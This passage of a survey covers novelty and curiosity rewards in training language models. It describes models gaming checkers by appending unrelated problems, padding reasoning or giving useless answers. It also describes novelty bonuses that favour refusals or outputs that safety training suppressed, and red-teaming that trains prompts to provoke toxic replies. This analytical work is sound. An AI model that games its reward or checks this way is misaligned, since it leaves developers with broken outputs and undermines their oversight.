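They test the definition on two televisions. The first shows random noise. The observer gradually learns that every picture is equally likely, and from then on no picture is harder to predict than any other, so the noise fails the novelty condition. The second occasionally switches to a new channel with a different, arbitrary kind of randomness. Each switch can be surprising, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so this television fails the learnability condition.

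The table illustrates this with made-up losses for a case where the observer has already learned the plain noise and the later channels happen to be stranger than the earlier ones.

| System | Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 40 | Loss on artifact 50 | Loss on artifact 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 10 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Open-ended | 30 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Plain noise | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Plain noise | 30 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
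| Random channels | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Random channels | 30 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

For the open-ended system, the loss rises from left to right and falls as the observer sees more artifacts. For plain noise, it does neither. For random channels, it rises from left to right but doesn't fall as the observer sees more artifacts.

POET, an earlier system that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, meets both conditions for a while. Random changes make the courses unpredictable, but each change is small, so knowing a course's ancestors helps an observer understand it. Hughes and colleagues expect the novelty to run out once the agents can cross every terrain the software can generate. They also argue that current language models are not open-ended for an observer who can model their training data, because a fixed dataset eventually stops providing anything new.

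### The observer decides what is interesting

Hughes and colleagues leave interest and value out of the definition and put them into the loss function, which determines what the observer tries to predict. The student ignores a paper's font and concentrates on its method. An observer whose loss covered only fonts could find a lab open-ended because it kept designing new typefaces, each building on the last, even if its science never changed. The only restriction is that the observer has to choose the loss before knowing anything about the system.

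Novelty and learnability together therefore don't guarantee useful results. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a field as broad as mathematics, an open-ended system might end up producing obscure theorems. They want ways to direct such systems towards artifacts that are useful as well as safe, but say that doing this without losing open-endedness is an unsolved problem.

They allow any observer in principle but give priority to humans, partly because the artifacts are supposed to be valuable to people and partly for safety. An artificial system with a better memory than ours could keep finding its own output novel and learnable after people could no longer follow it.

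The definition is also hard to use directly as a reward, because it describes a whole sequence of artifacts and training has to score individual rollouts. Its learnability condition is strict too, since a single useless artifact that leaves the loss unchanged would violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version in which the loss only has to be unlikely to rise. For training, they suggest placing a "proxy observer" inside the system to steer the system towards what the human observer would find novel and learnable. A language model is an obvious candidate for the proxy observer.

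### Asking a language model what is interesting

Suppose a household robot has learned to put three cups on a table. It could then learn to set out four cups, then five, then four cups and a spoon. Each task is slightly new and easy to learn, but the robot would never learn to cook. *OMNI* (2023), which Lehman and Stanley wrote with two colleagues, argues that nobody has defined "interesting" precisely enough to measure it, but that language models have absorbed a sense of it from human writing. OMNI therefore uses a language model to judge which learnable tasks are interesting enough for an agent to pursue.

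*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also has a model invent the tasks and write the code for their environments. The model can't read the whole archive of earlier tasks at once, so it works from a small batch of related ones. Afterwards, the software retrieves the archived tasks most similar to the new one, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them. The paper compares this to a researcher who has an idea and then checks the literature before publishing. The separate check makes sense because models are often better at recognizing a good solution than at producing one.

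*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley et al., 2023) applies the idea to text. A language model writes variations on existing texts and evaluates their quality and diversity, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which to keep. This makes quality-diversity search possible for stories and poems, whose quality no simple program can measure.

These methods depend on the judge, but they use it differently from the rewards for novel strategies that a model learned to exploit. In OMNI, the judge chooses tasks and the agent earns its reward by succeeding at them, so it can't earn more by making an ordinary action look original to the judge. A model trained to invent tasks that the judge likes could exploit the judge in this way.

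Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will generalize. OMNI is based on what a human would want to learn next, and an artificial system with different knowledge and a different way of learning may benefit from something else. A language model also has no special insight into what it is about to learn. The MAGELLAN method (Gaven et al., 2025) tries to provide some of that insight by having a language-model agent predict its own learning progress and choose its goals accordingly.

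How much this criticism matters depends on what the system is for. Herrmann and Schmidhuber want a system that improves itself without human guidance, possibly in fields where human intuition is no help. A developer who wants a model to write stories or proofs for people has good reason to prefer human judgments of what is interesting, even if they aren't the fastest way for the model to learn.

### Compression progress

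Schmidhuber has long argued that interest can be measured without copying human judgement. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he proposes that an observer finds data interesting while learning to compress it. A compressor is any model that describes data in fewer bits by using their regularities. The agent stores everything it has observed, keeps improving its compressor, and earns the number of bits it saves:

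reward = bits needed to encode the history before learning − bits needed afterwards

An agent in a dark room soon stops earning reward because it has already compressed its observations to almost nothing, and an agent watching white noise earns none because it can't compress the noise at all. Discovering Newton's law of gravity would bring a large reward because the law takes only a short program to write down but shortens the description of every falling apple ever observed.

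This is learning progress with compression as the measure of learning. Schmidhuber extends it to art, music and jokes. In his account, a good new song is unfamiliar enough to surprise the listener, yet familiar enough for them to find the pattern quickly. The idea is also close to the definition of open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues give an alternative version of that definition, in which novelty means that later artifacts take more bits to describe given a fixed history, and learnability means that a longer history reduces the number of bits needed.

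A practical difficulty is that an agent finds out how much it can learn from something only by learning it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as the progress that the agent can expect in future, and ask whether past progress predicts it. They analyse how the shortest available description of some data shrinks as the observer considers more complex models. If the last breakthrough came at complexity m and the observer has now searched up to complexity t, then under two of their three assumptions about what data are like:

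probability of another breakthrough ≈ 2^−(t − m)

This leaves out a correction that depends on the length of the data. If complexity rises by ten bits without a breakthrough, another breakthrough becomes about a thousand times less likely. The size of earlier breakthroughs hardly matters, although many practical methods rely on that size. Under the third assumption, which favours data that are quick to compute, the expected progress is close to zero from the start.

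The theory involves running times too long for any real computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every short program in three simple computing systems, about 2.3 billion programs in the largest case. The expected remaining progress again shrank as the time since the last breakthrough grew. They have not tested the rule on what a language model learns from text. They also accept that content can matter, since patience may help with a mathematical proof where it would not help with noisy data.

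### Puzzles with hidden keys

The best-known objection to compression progress comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, he recalls hearing Schmidhuber propose compression progress as the only goal an advanced AI would need. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI could get more compression progress than science and art provide by building a device that encrypts a regular stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

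Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a random 256-bit key hidden from the agent. The result looks like noise, so the agent's compressor needs about a million bits to store it. When the device reveals the key, the compressor can replace the stream with the key and a short description of the device. This saves more than 900,000 bits, and the device can repeat the process with a new key.

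Schmidhuber's framework allows a partial reply. It rewards what the compressor learns, so a designer could score the old and new versions of the compressor on the same history, including the key. The first puzzle would still earn a reward, because the compressor has to learn how the cipher works. After a few more puzzles, the old version could already use a revealed key, and the new version would have no advantage. This works only if the compressor can use later data to describe earlier data. A model that reads strictly in order would reach each stream before its key, so it could still improve by memorizing the stream.

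The agent could also change the puzzle so that the device uses 20-bit keys and never reveals them. The compressor can then find each key by trying about a million possibilities. Each key it finds is its own discovery and saves nearly a million bits. Schmidhuber notes that an agent should lose interest when compressing something takes too much computation, but this search takes little.

An agent could maximize compression progress by working through endless puzzles that teach it nothing else, so compression progress is an incomplete goal.

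The objection succeeds against that version of the proposal, but it is weaker against *Driven by Compression Progress*. There, Schmidhuber writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve externally posed problems, and that curiosity helps when rewards for solving them are rare. In such a system, the puzzles are a danger only if the curiosity reward is large enough to compete with the reward for the task.

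Schmidhuber also states that in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help to predict the future. The puzzles break this assumption, because a random key explains a million past bits but doesn't help to predict the next puzzle. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's rule doesn't obviously help, since a device that has just produced a breakthrough would look like a promising source of more. The learnability condition does help, because a series of puzzles with unrelated keys is like the television with random channels. Once the observer understands the device, solving old puzzles doesn't make the next stream any easier to predict. Rewarding only progress that carries over to unseen data would apply the same test.

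An agent could still pass that test with something useless. It could invent a language and keep adding rules that build on the earlier ones, so that each new text was surprising but easier to predict for anyone who had studied the previous texts. The language would stay novel and learnable for as long as the agent kept extending it. To rule this out, the observer needs a loss function that gives no weight to invented grammar, and someone has to choose that loss function in advance.

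## How can novelty be joined to quality so that it is not gamed?

A learnable pattern isn't necessarily worth having, so practical methods pair a novelty score with a separate measure of quality. How they combine the two matters because, given the same responses and scores, one formula penalizes strange mistakes only lightly, while another discourages ordinary correct answers.

### Adding, multiplying and gating

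Suppose a model writes four rollouts for a problem. Two are correct and two are wrong, and each pair contains an ordinary rollout and an unusual one. The table shows each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean.

| Reward | Ordinary correct (novelty 0.1) | Unusual correct (novelty 0.9) | Ordinary wrong (novelty 0.2) | Unusual wrong (novelty 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
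| Correctness plus half the novelty | 0.29 | 0.69 | −0.66 | −0.31 |
| Correctness times novelty | −0.15 | 0.65 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Half the novelty added to correct answers only | 0.43 | 0.83 | −0.63 | −0.63 |

When novelty is added to quality, training penalizes the unusual wrong answer less than half as much as the ordinary wrong one. Giving novelty more weight makes this worse, and above a weight of 1.25 the unusual wrong answer would get a higher reward than the ordinary correct one.

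Multiplying quality by novelty gives wrong answers no reward, but it gives the ordinary correct answer only 0.1, which is below the group's average of 0.25. Training therefore makes that answer less likely, even though the model still fails half the time. In DARLING, multiplication did slightly better than addition, but only on open-ended prompts, which have no single right answer for training to make less likely.

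If a gate limits the novelty bonus to correct answers, every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, whatever the bonus's weight. But on an easy problem, a correct answer with low novelty can still get a negative advantage. If seven of eight rollouts are correct and six of those have a novelty of 0.9, the seventh, with a novelty of 0.1, has an advantage of −0.17. Capping the bonus prevents this. In a group of G rollouts with at least one wrong answer, no correct answer's reward falls below the group mean if the largest possible bonus is less than 1/(G − 1), or about 0.14 for a group of eight.

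If all four rollouts are wrong but have the same novelty scores as before, addition gives them advantages of −0.21, 0.19, −0.16 and 0.19, so the model trains on novelty alone. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge these to −1.13, 1.00, −0.86 and 1.00, about as large as if two of the rollouts had been correct. Multiplication and gating give all four an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

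### Adding the bonus after the group comparison

The method in *ExTra* uses a gate but waits until GRPO has calculated the advantages before adding the bonus. A wrong answer keeps its GRPO advantage, and a correct one gets:

advantage = GRPO advantage + γ × (1 − highest similarity)

The highest similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the response and its closest match among the other correct answers in the group and a few stored from earlier groups. A strategy that appears twice in the same group can therefore earn almost nothing, even if the model has never used it before.

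In the four-rollout example, adding half the novelty at this later point gives 0.55, 0.95, −0.50 and −0.50. The wrong answers keep the advantages they would have had without any novelty bonus. If all four answers were correct, none would have a negative advantage, but ordinary answers could still become less likely, because probabilities add up to 1 and making unusual answers much more likely leaves less for the rest. *ExTra* gives an algebraic argument for adding the bonus later, but its experiments don't compare this with adding it earlier.

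The novelty bonus has the most influence on easy problems. In a group of six answers, GRPO gives a lone correct answer an advantage of 2.24, but when five are correct, each gets only 0.45, so the same bonus changes their advantage far more.

When every rollout on a problem fails, the method restarts the model from a promising part of a failed attempt. The table shows average results for Qwen3-1.7B on six mathematics benchmarks.

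| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| GRPO with restarts | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with the novelty bonus | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Both, γ = 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| Both, γ = 1 (the standard setting) | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| Both, γ = 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

The bonus helped more than the restarts, but nearly three-quarters of the full method's gain in pass@16 came from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, where the full method solved nine more of the sixty problems. On Nemotron-1.5B, a stronger model, pass@16 rose from 77.2% to 79.8%.

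Even with the gate, the weight on the novelty bonus mattered. With γ = 5, the model did worse than with no bonus. The kind of novelty mattered too. When the researchers kept the gate but replaced embedding distance with surprisal or unused 4-grams, pass@16 fell from 73.2% to about 68%.

### Can a bonus leave the best policy unchanged?

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* tries to make its bonus safe with a mathematical guarantee. Its method, DIVER, builds on potential-based shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

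bonus for moving from s to s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and an agent passes through states with potentials of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0. It earns bonuses of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5, which total 0. All routes with the same starting and ending potentials earn the same total bonus, so the bonus can guide an agent during learning without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999.

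DIVER uses the diversity of the text written so far as the potential. This potential doesn't return to 0 at the end, so the bonuses add up to the diversity of the finished response, multiplied by a discount. If two correct answers have diversities of 0.2 and 0.6, they get the same task reward, but the second gets a larger total bonus. The guarantee therefore doesn't seem to apply, and the method gives an ordinary diversity bonus.

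The guarantee would also defeat the purpose of the bonus, because the task reward alone doesn't favour using several correct methods over using just one, and shaping that left the set of best policies unchanged wouldn't either.

DIVER's practical protections matter more. It pays the bonus only for correct answers, caps the diversity score at 0.65, and multiplies that score by a weight that starts at 0.1 and falls during training. The bonus therefore cannot exceed 0.065, well below the limit of 0.14 that would protect ordinary correct answers in a group of eight containing both correct and incorrect answers. When all eight answers are correct, however, GRPO's division cancels the weight, so lowering it has no effect.

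The researchers tested the gate by changing which responses received the bonus. Giving it to all responses, or only to wrong ones, severely reduced test accuracy. It also made responses much longer, because extra text made them more diverse. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed low. Giving the bonus only to correct responses avoided both problems.

With the gate, DIVER tried two simple measures of diversity, one based on overlapping word sequences and the other on formulas that appear in no other response. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with the word measure and 43.0% with the formula measure, compared with 40.7% for a GRPO variant that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The formula measure compares strings of symbols, so a model can earn the diversity reward by renaming a variable.

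### A separate threshold for every prompt

Stories and suggestions have no correct answer to match, so a gate for them needs a quality score and a cut-off. The method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, called MoDA, calculates the cut-off separately for each prompt. Before training, the original model writes five responses and a reward model scores them:

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

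If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. A single threshold for all prompts would be too easy to meet on some and impossible to meet on others.

During training, the model writes six responses, each with a different instruction such as "You are role 3". A response that reaches the quality threshold earns a bonus for its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. Every response also earns a quality reward, which levels off well above the threshold. Responses lose reward if they are too long, in the wrong language or badly formatted. Users who want one ordinary answer can leave out the role.

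The researchers compared this reward with simpler ones, using Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Accuracy in the table is averaged over seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. The last column gives the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended prompts.

| Reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Distance between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
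| Quality alone | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Novelty alone | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality plus novelty, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality plus novelty, weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA, weight 100 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

At a weight of 100, the model trained with the gate reached 71.6% accuracy, while the one trained with plain addition reached 5.4%. The model trained with plain addition still got 61.6% right without a role, so it could still answer correctly but had learned to give useless answers when it received a role. Addition with a weight of 1 came fairly close to MoDA on both accuracy and variety, so part of the gate's value is that the designer doesn't have to find a suitable weight.

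MoDA's weight of 100 is not comparable to the weight of 5 that did so much damage in *ExTra*, because MoDA adds its bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. That division shrinks large rewards back to an ordinary scale, while a bonus added after it keeps its full size.

The gate worked less well when the model reasoned before answering. On NoveltyBench, the average distance between answers rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but the benchmark's quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The reward model set the gate's threshold, and responses that met it were evidently not always good by the benchmark's standard.

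### When there is no answer key

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes EVOL-RL, a method for training a model on mathematics problems without answers to check against. EVOL-RL samples 64 responses per problem, uses the most common answer as the reference, and trains on 32 of the responses.

An earlier method, TTRL, simply rewards agreement with the majority, which encourages the model to become more and more uniform. EVOL-RL adds a novelty score between 0 and 1, based on the similarity of the reasoning. It ranks majority answers only against one another, and does the same for minority answers:

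reward for a majority answer = 0.5 + 0.5 × novelty

reward for a minority answer = −1 + 0.5 × novelty

Majority answers receive rewards from 0.5 to 1 and minority answers from −1 to −0.5, so a minority answer always scores below a majority one, however novel it is. Unusual minority answers still score higher than ordinary minority answers. Zhou and colleagues include this difference because the majority may be wrong, and a model penalized equally for every alternative can get stuck on its most common mistake.

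They also rescale the novelty scores on each side so that the least novel response gets 0 and the most novel gets 1. If all the majority answers use nearly identical reasoning, trivial differences then determine which one gets the full bonus.

Besides the novelty reward, EVOL-RL adds an entropy bonus to TTRL and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The table separates the effect of these two changes from that of the novelty reward. It shows pass@16 on AIME 2025 for Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 30.0% before training.

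| Training problems | TTRL | With the two other changes | With the novelty reward as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 29.9% | 34.8% | 41.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 18.5% | 37.4% | 42.0% |

Novelty accounted for more than half of the improvement after training on MATH-500 but only about a fifth after training on AIME 2024. The majority answer also became more accurate under EVOL-RL, while under TTRL it soon stopped improving.

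Zhou and colleagues prove a result that fits the purpose of a diversity bonus better than DIVER's guarantee does. They consider a reward for correctness plus λ times the average difference between pairs of responses. If solutions fall into distinct methods and λ is small enough, the best policy gives only correct answers and uses every method. "Small enough" means:

λ < 1 / (2 × largest possible difference)

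The 2 appears because an unusual response is different from the others and also makes the others more different from it. Gates may still be needed even though the proof covers plain addition without one, because the proof describes only the best possible policy, not what happens during training. A model that hasn't yet found a correct answer to a problem can still learn to produce unusual failures. The proof also assumes that the reward identifies correct answers, which a majority vote doesn't guarantee.

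### Text that the checker ignores

A gate can enforce only what its checker examines. An answer matcher checks only the final answer, so the model trained with DQO could append unrelated problems and still receive its bonus. DIVER and the method in *ExTra* could be gamed in the same way, since both compare whole responses but check only the answer. In DIVER's evaluation, a language model ranked responses partly on relevance and efficiency and put DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases, so padding was probably not a serious problem there.

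Rewarding novelty also magnifies the checker's mistakes. Suppose a solution with nonsensical reasoning happens to reach the right answer and has a novelty of 0.9, while a sound, standard solution has a novelty of 0.1. A gate that gives each correct answer 1 plus half its novelty rewards them 1.45 and 1.05. Multiplying correctness by novelty gives them 0.9 and 0.1, so the nonsensical solution gets nine times the reward of the sound one.

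One remedy is to have the checker read the whole response, but a reward model can miss flaws too. MoDA's reward model favoured wordy answers, and after training, GLM-4-9B began its responses with needless phrases such as "As a model". Its NoveltyBench quality score fell from 4.1 to 2.7. Removing the phrases raised the score to 3.3, so they explain less than half of the fall.

Another way to prevent gaming is to penalise specific tricks, as MoDA does with its length and language penalties. This works only if the designer anticipates the trick and makes the penalty strong enough. GLM-4-9B mixed languages so often that MoDA needed a much larger language penalty for it than for Qwen.

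A designer could also calculate novelty only on the part of a response that leads to the answer. This would stop models from appending extra problems after the answer, though they could still pad the reasoning before it.

### Problems the model cannot yet solve

A correctness gate removes the novelty bonus, and with it the incentive to explore, on problems where every rollout fails. DIVER's experiments suggest that rewarding unusual failures works worse than the gate, yet Gao and colleagues improved results on number puzzles by giving a bonus only to wrong answers. In those puzzles, new text usually meant a new attempt, whereas DIVER's test rewarded differences in long mathematical solutions, where a model could raise its score by rambling. Rewarding failures therefore looks more promising when the novelty score measures differences in what the model tried rather than differences in the text.

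The restarts in *ExTra* avoid paying for failures altogether. When all rollouts for a problem fail, the software:

1. Cuts each response into partial solutions of different lengths.
2. Calculates the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions over each partial solution, and smooths the scores across similar ones.
3. Picks the partial solution with the lowest score, where the model was least uncertain.
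4. Asks the model to continue from that point in a later batch, and rewards it if the completed solution is correct.

The model's overall success rate is an average over the ways it might begin. Suppose 90% of its openings lead to success 0.5% of the time and the other 10% lead to success 5.5% of the time, so that it succeeds 1% of the time overall. Six fresh attempts have about a 6% chance of producing a correct answer, while six attempts from one of the better openings have about a 29% chance.

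The hard part is recognising a better opening. In a test on 600 partial solutions, lower entropy was only weakly correlated with a higher success rate (−0.23). The test used problems that the model had solved at least once in 32 attempts, so it doesn't show whether entropy can find a useful opening to a problem the model has never solved. Restarting can't help if no opening the model can produce leads to a correct answer.

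The update also applies only to the tokens the model writes after the restart. It teaches the model to finish from a good opening, but doesn't directly make it more likely to write that opening by itself.

Graded quality scores are another way for a model to learn from a group of failures. In MoDA, a response below the threshold gets no novelty bonus, but better failures still get a higher quality reward than worse ones. For programming, a designer could do something similar by rewarding the share of tests a program passes and rewarding novelty only above some minimum share. A mathematics problem with a single final answer allows no partial credit unless something evaluates the reasoning, and a model can learn to exploit that evaluation too.

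## Does rewarding novelty make a model strange, evasive or inclined to test limits?

A model rewarded for novelty usually pads whatever part of a response the checker overlooks, which wastes the reader's time but does little other harm. Some people expect worse from these models, including text that nobody can follow, answers that avoid the question, and behaviour that developers have deliberately trained out. Experiments clearly support the worry about strangeness. The evidence for evasion is mostly indirect, and the case that novelty rewards lead models to test limits still rests on theory and analogy.

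### Strange output has other causes too

Models trained with novelty bonuses have switched languages halfway through a solution, reflected on how hard the problem was, and added unrelated problems after the answer. But other rewards can also lead to strange output. *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes a Qwen3-4B model trained to write stories using a judge's scores on a fixed list of criteria, with no novelty bonus. The scores rose steadily, but the stories did not get consistently better. Some contained stray non-English tokens, and in one, the words "had covered small-town oddities for" were followed by a string of meaningless symbols.

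That model's output became less random as these oddities appeared. Its score for repeated word sequences rose from 11.5 before training to 13.6. A stray foreign word in a story is therefore weak evidence that anyone rewarded the model for novelty, since the judge may just have failed to penalize the word.

The same paper's main method compares stories in pairs and introduces the criteria one at a time. The researchers also tried adding an embedding novelty bonus to this method, both alone and with a "usefulness" bonus inspired by Schmidhuber's ideas about compression. The table shows win rates against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-5.2.

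| Training | Creative Writing v3, win rate | FictionBench, win rate | LechMazur, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 69.3% | 73.9% | 80.9 |
| With the novelty bonus | 48.9% | 60.0% | 82.2 |
| With the novelty and usefulness bonuses | 51.1% | 66.0% | 82.3 |

The bonus raised the LechMazur score, which partly measures whether a story includes the elements that the prompt asked for, but lowered both win rates. The fall on Creative Writing v3 could be noise, because changing only the order of the criteria moved that win rate between 51.4% and 72.1%. The fall to 60.0% on FictionBench is less likely to be noise, because the reordered versions all scored at least 73.9%. The judge preferred the less novel stories, but the win rates don't show whether it found the others strange, dull or badly constructed.

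### Can people still follow the reasoning?

Strangeness matters more in a model's reasoning than in its stories, because people read the reasoning to find mistakes. In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) discuss the risks of AI systems that keep generating new behaviour, and suggest that these systems write out their reasoning in natural language so that people can audit it.

A surprisal bonus, which rewards a model for using improbable words, seems likely to make its reasoning harder to read. People read quickly when they can roughly guess what comes next, and the predictions of a model trained on human writing are similar to their guesses, so words the model rates as improbable will probably slow readers down. A reward for unusual strategies doesn't directly have this effect, because a model can explain an unusual proof in ordinary sentences.

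Most experiments on novelty bonuses report accuracy and variety, which are poor measures of readability. The closest evidence is the evaluation in which a language model usually preferred DIVER's responses, partly for their relevance and efficiency. This suggests that a small, gated bonus need not make the text hard to read. Reasoning can also become hard to read without a novelty reward, which is why DeepSeek-AI rewarded its model for staying in one language.

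A better test would be to take solutions from models trained with and without a novelty bonus, plant an error in each, and measure how often and how quickly people find it.

Hughes and colleagues point out that a system stops being open-ended for people once they can't understand its output, because it then fails the learnability condition. Unreadable novelty therefore fails by the field's own standard, but a training reward reflects that standard only if it includes some measure of what a human reader can learn.

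### Refusals and digressions

Novelty rewards have already produced mild evasion, when models digressed by adding unrelated problems after their answers. Stronger evidence comes from the MoDA experiments, where a heavily weighted, ungated novelty reward taught a model to give useless answers whenever it received a role.

Refusals are harder to assess, because accuracy scores count "I can't solve this" as a wrong answer. A novelty bonus could encourage them. Suppose a model responds eight times to a problem it can't solve, using the same mistaken method seven times and declining to answer once. If each response's bonus is the share of the other responses that differ from it, the refusal gets 1 and each mistaken attempt gets 0.14. All the task rewards are 0, so GRPO turns these bonuses into advantages of +2.65 for the refusal and −0.38 for each mistaken attempt, and the model becomes more likely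 to refuse.

This incentive weakens quickly because refusals resemble one another. If three rollouts decline in the same way and the other five try five different methods, each refusal earns 0.71 and each attempt earns 1. If the bonus is based on how often each final answer has appeared during training, the bonus for "no answer" would soon shrink. Digressions can keep earning the reward because there is always another subject to change to, so a novelty reward is more likely to produce a model that digresses than one that refuses.

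An open-ended system can also drift away from the work people want from it, even if each result is new and correct. Hughes and colleagues' warning about obscure theorems is an example.

### Do forbidden responses look novel?

Developers train models to avoid certain outputs, such as help with serious crimes or actions that the user hasn't authorized. If the training works, the model hardly ever produces them. Most novelty bonuses are largest for rare outputs, so the more thoroughly safety training suppresses a behaviour, the larger the bonus for it. With a bonus of 1/√N, where N counts how often the model has done something, the ten-thousandth ordinary reply earns 0.01 and the first forbidden one earns 1. With a surprisal bonus, a response with a probability of one in a thousand earns about 10 bits and one with a probability of one in a million earns about 20.

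The closest published version of this argument comes from Sheth and colleagues, who warn that systems built to seek diversity can end up exploring unsafe regions. They offer this warning as a reason for research and don't test it.

One weakness in the argument is that a model can receive a bonus only for behaviour it samples. Training on 10,000 prompts with eight rollouts each produces 80,000 responses. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million has about an 8% chance of appearing in them, so the model will probably never receive the large bonus for it. A behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand should appear about 80 times. The greater danger is therefore behaviour that safety training has made uncommon but not eliminated.

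The bonus is also no larger for forbidden output than for anything else equally unfamiliar. A string of random digits is just as unfamiliar and much easier to produce, so a model rewarded for novelty alone would probably find nonsense first. But filtering out the nonsense strengthens the argument that the bonus leads a model to test limits. Suppose 1,000 kinds of output remain untried, of which 900 are nonsense, 90 are sensible and harmless, and 10, or 1%, are forbidden. A gate that rejects only nonsense leaves 100 kinds, and the forbidden share rises to 10%. That share keeps rising as the model tries the harmless kinds, just as it did in the online shop.

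What the task reward covers matters more than either point. Suppose a model should refuse a request, and it refuses in seven rollouts but complies in the eighth. If nothing else distinguishes the rollouts, the arithmetic for refusals is reversed, and compliance gets the advantage of +2.65. If the task reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, compliance earns a higher total reward only when the weight on novelty exceeds about 1.17. The risk is greatest when the task reward doesn't distinguish refusing from complying, for example when developers train a model on mathematics or web browsing and assume that its earlier safety training will hold.

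### Novelty combined with a reward for harm

One line of work rewards novelty and harmful results together, on purpose. Developers look for a model's weaknesses by red teaming, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour before release. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained one language model to write prompts for another. A classifier scored how toxic the second model's reply was, and the first model received:

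reward = toxicity of the reply − penalty for unnatural text + entropy bonus + novelty

The novelty term compares each prompt with every earlier prompt from the same training run, by overlapping word sequences and embedding similarity, so repeating a successful prompt earns less reward each time. The penalty for unnatural text keeps the prompts close to what an ordinary language model would write, so the tester can't earn the novelty reward by writing gibberish.

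In a test where the target model continued film reviews, adding the entropy and novelty terms made the prompts much more varied, while the share of toxic replies stayed about the same. Against models that follow instructions, including Dolly-7B, adding the terms increased both the number of toxic replies and the variety of prompts. The method also provoked toxic replies from a LLaMA2 model trained extensively on human preferences.

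These experiments directly rewarded toxic replies, so the results don't show that novelty by itself leads a model towards harm. When Sun and colleagues added the same kind of novelty terms to a reward for good summaries, the models wrote summaries with more varied wording. In both cases, the novelty terms made the models produce a wider range of whatever the main reward favoured.

This should still concern designers, because the main reward is never perfect. Hong and colleagues' method trains a model to search for many different prompts that score well with a toxicity classifier. Similarly, a model trained with a novelty term and a flawed reward for helpfulness searches for many different responses that score well, and some of them may exploit the reward's flaws. Developers might then have to find dozens of exploits, whereas without the novelty term the model might settle on one that they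 could notice and fix.

### Exploration that destroys the explorer

The most rigorous argument that exploration is dangerous concerns idealized agents. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption. They study agents that are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment a computer could simulate.

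To have such a guarantee, an agent must keep trying every action forever, because one that has always turned out badly might later start to work well. If an action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and with endless attempts it falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen or the agent will permanently lose the ability to cause it. The agent will therefore either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since an agent with normal powers in the real world could always find some way to destroy itself.

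The theorem assumes that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. But the guarantee offers little protection, because an agent in an inescapable trap still counts as optimal if it acts as well as anything could from that position.

Cohen and colleagues apply the result to all the agents then known to have this guarantee, including some that explore to gain information. Rewarding information gain solves the noisy TV problem, but an experiment that destroys an agent can still give it a great deal of information.

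A language model trained for a few hundred steps with a fading bonus has no such guarantee and doesn't explore forever, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will come to harm. Still, here too, a novelty measure contains no information about whether an action can be undone.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor act in its place. Over time, it does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less. In a small simulated world with traps, it did better than both the earlier agents and a weak mentor. Mentee still seeks information, but a mentor who knows the dangers chooses the experiments. This works only if such a mentor exists, and the mentor's knowledge limits which discoveries are possible.

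### Steering a system that is meant to surprise

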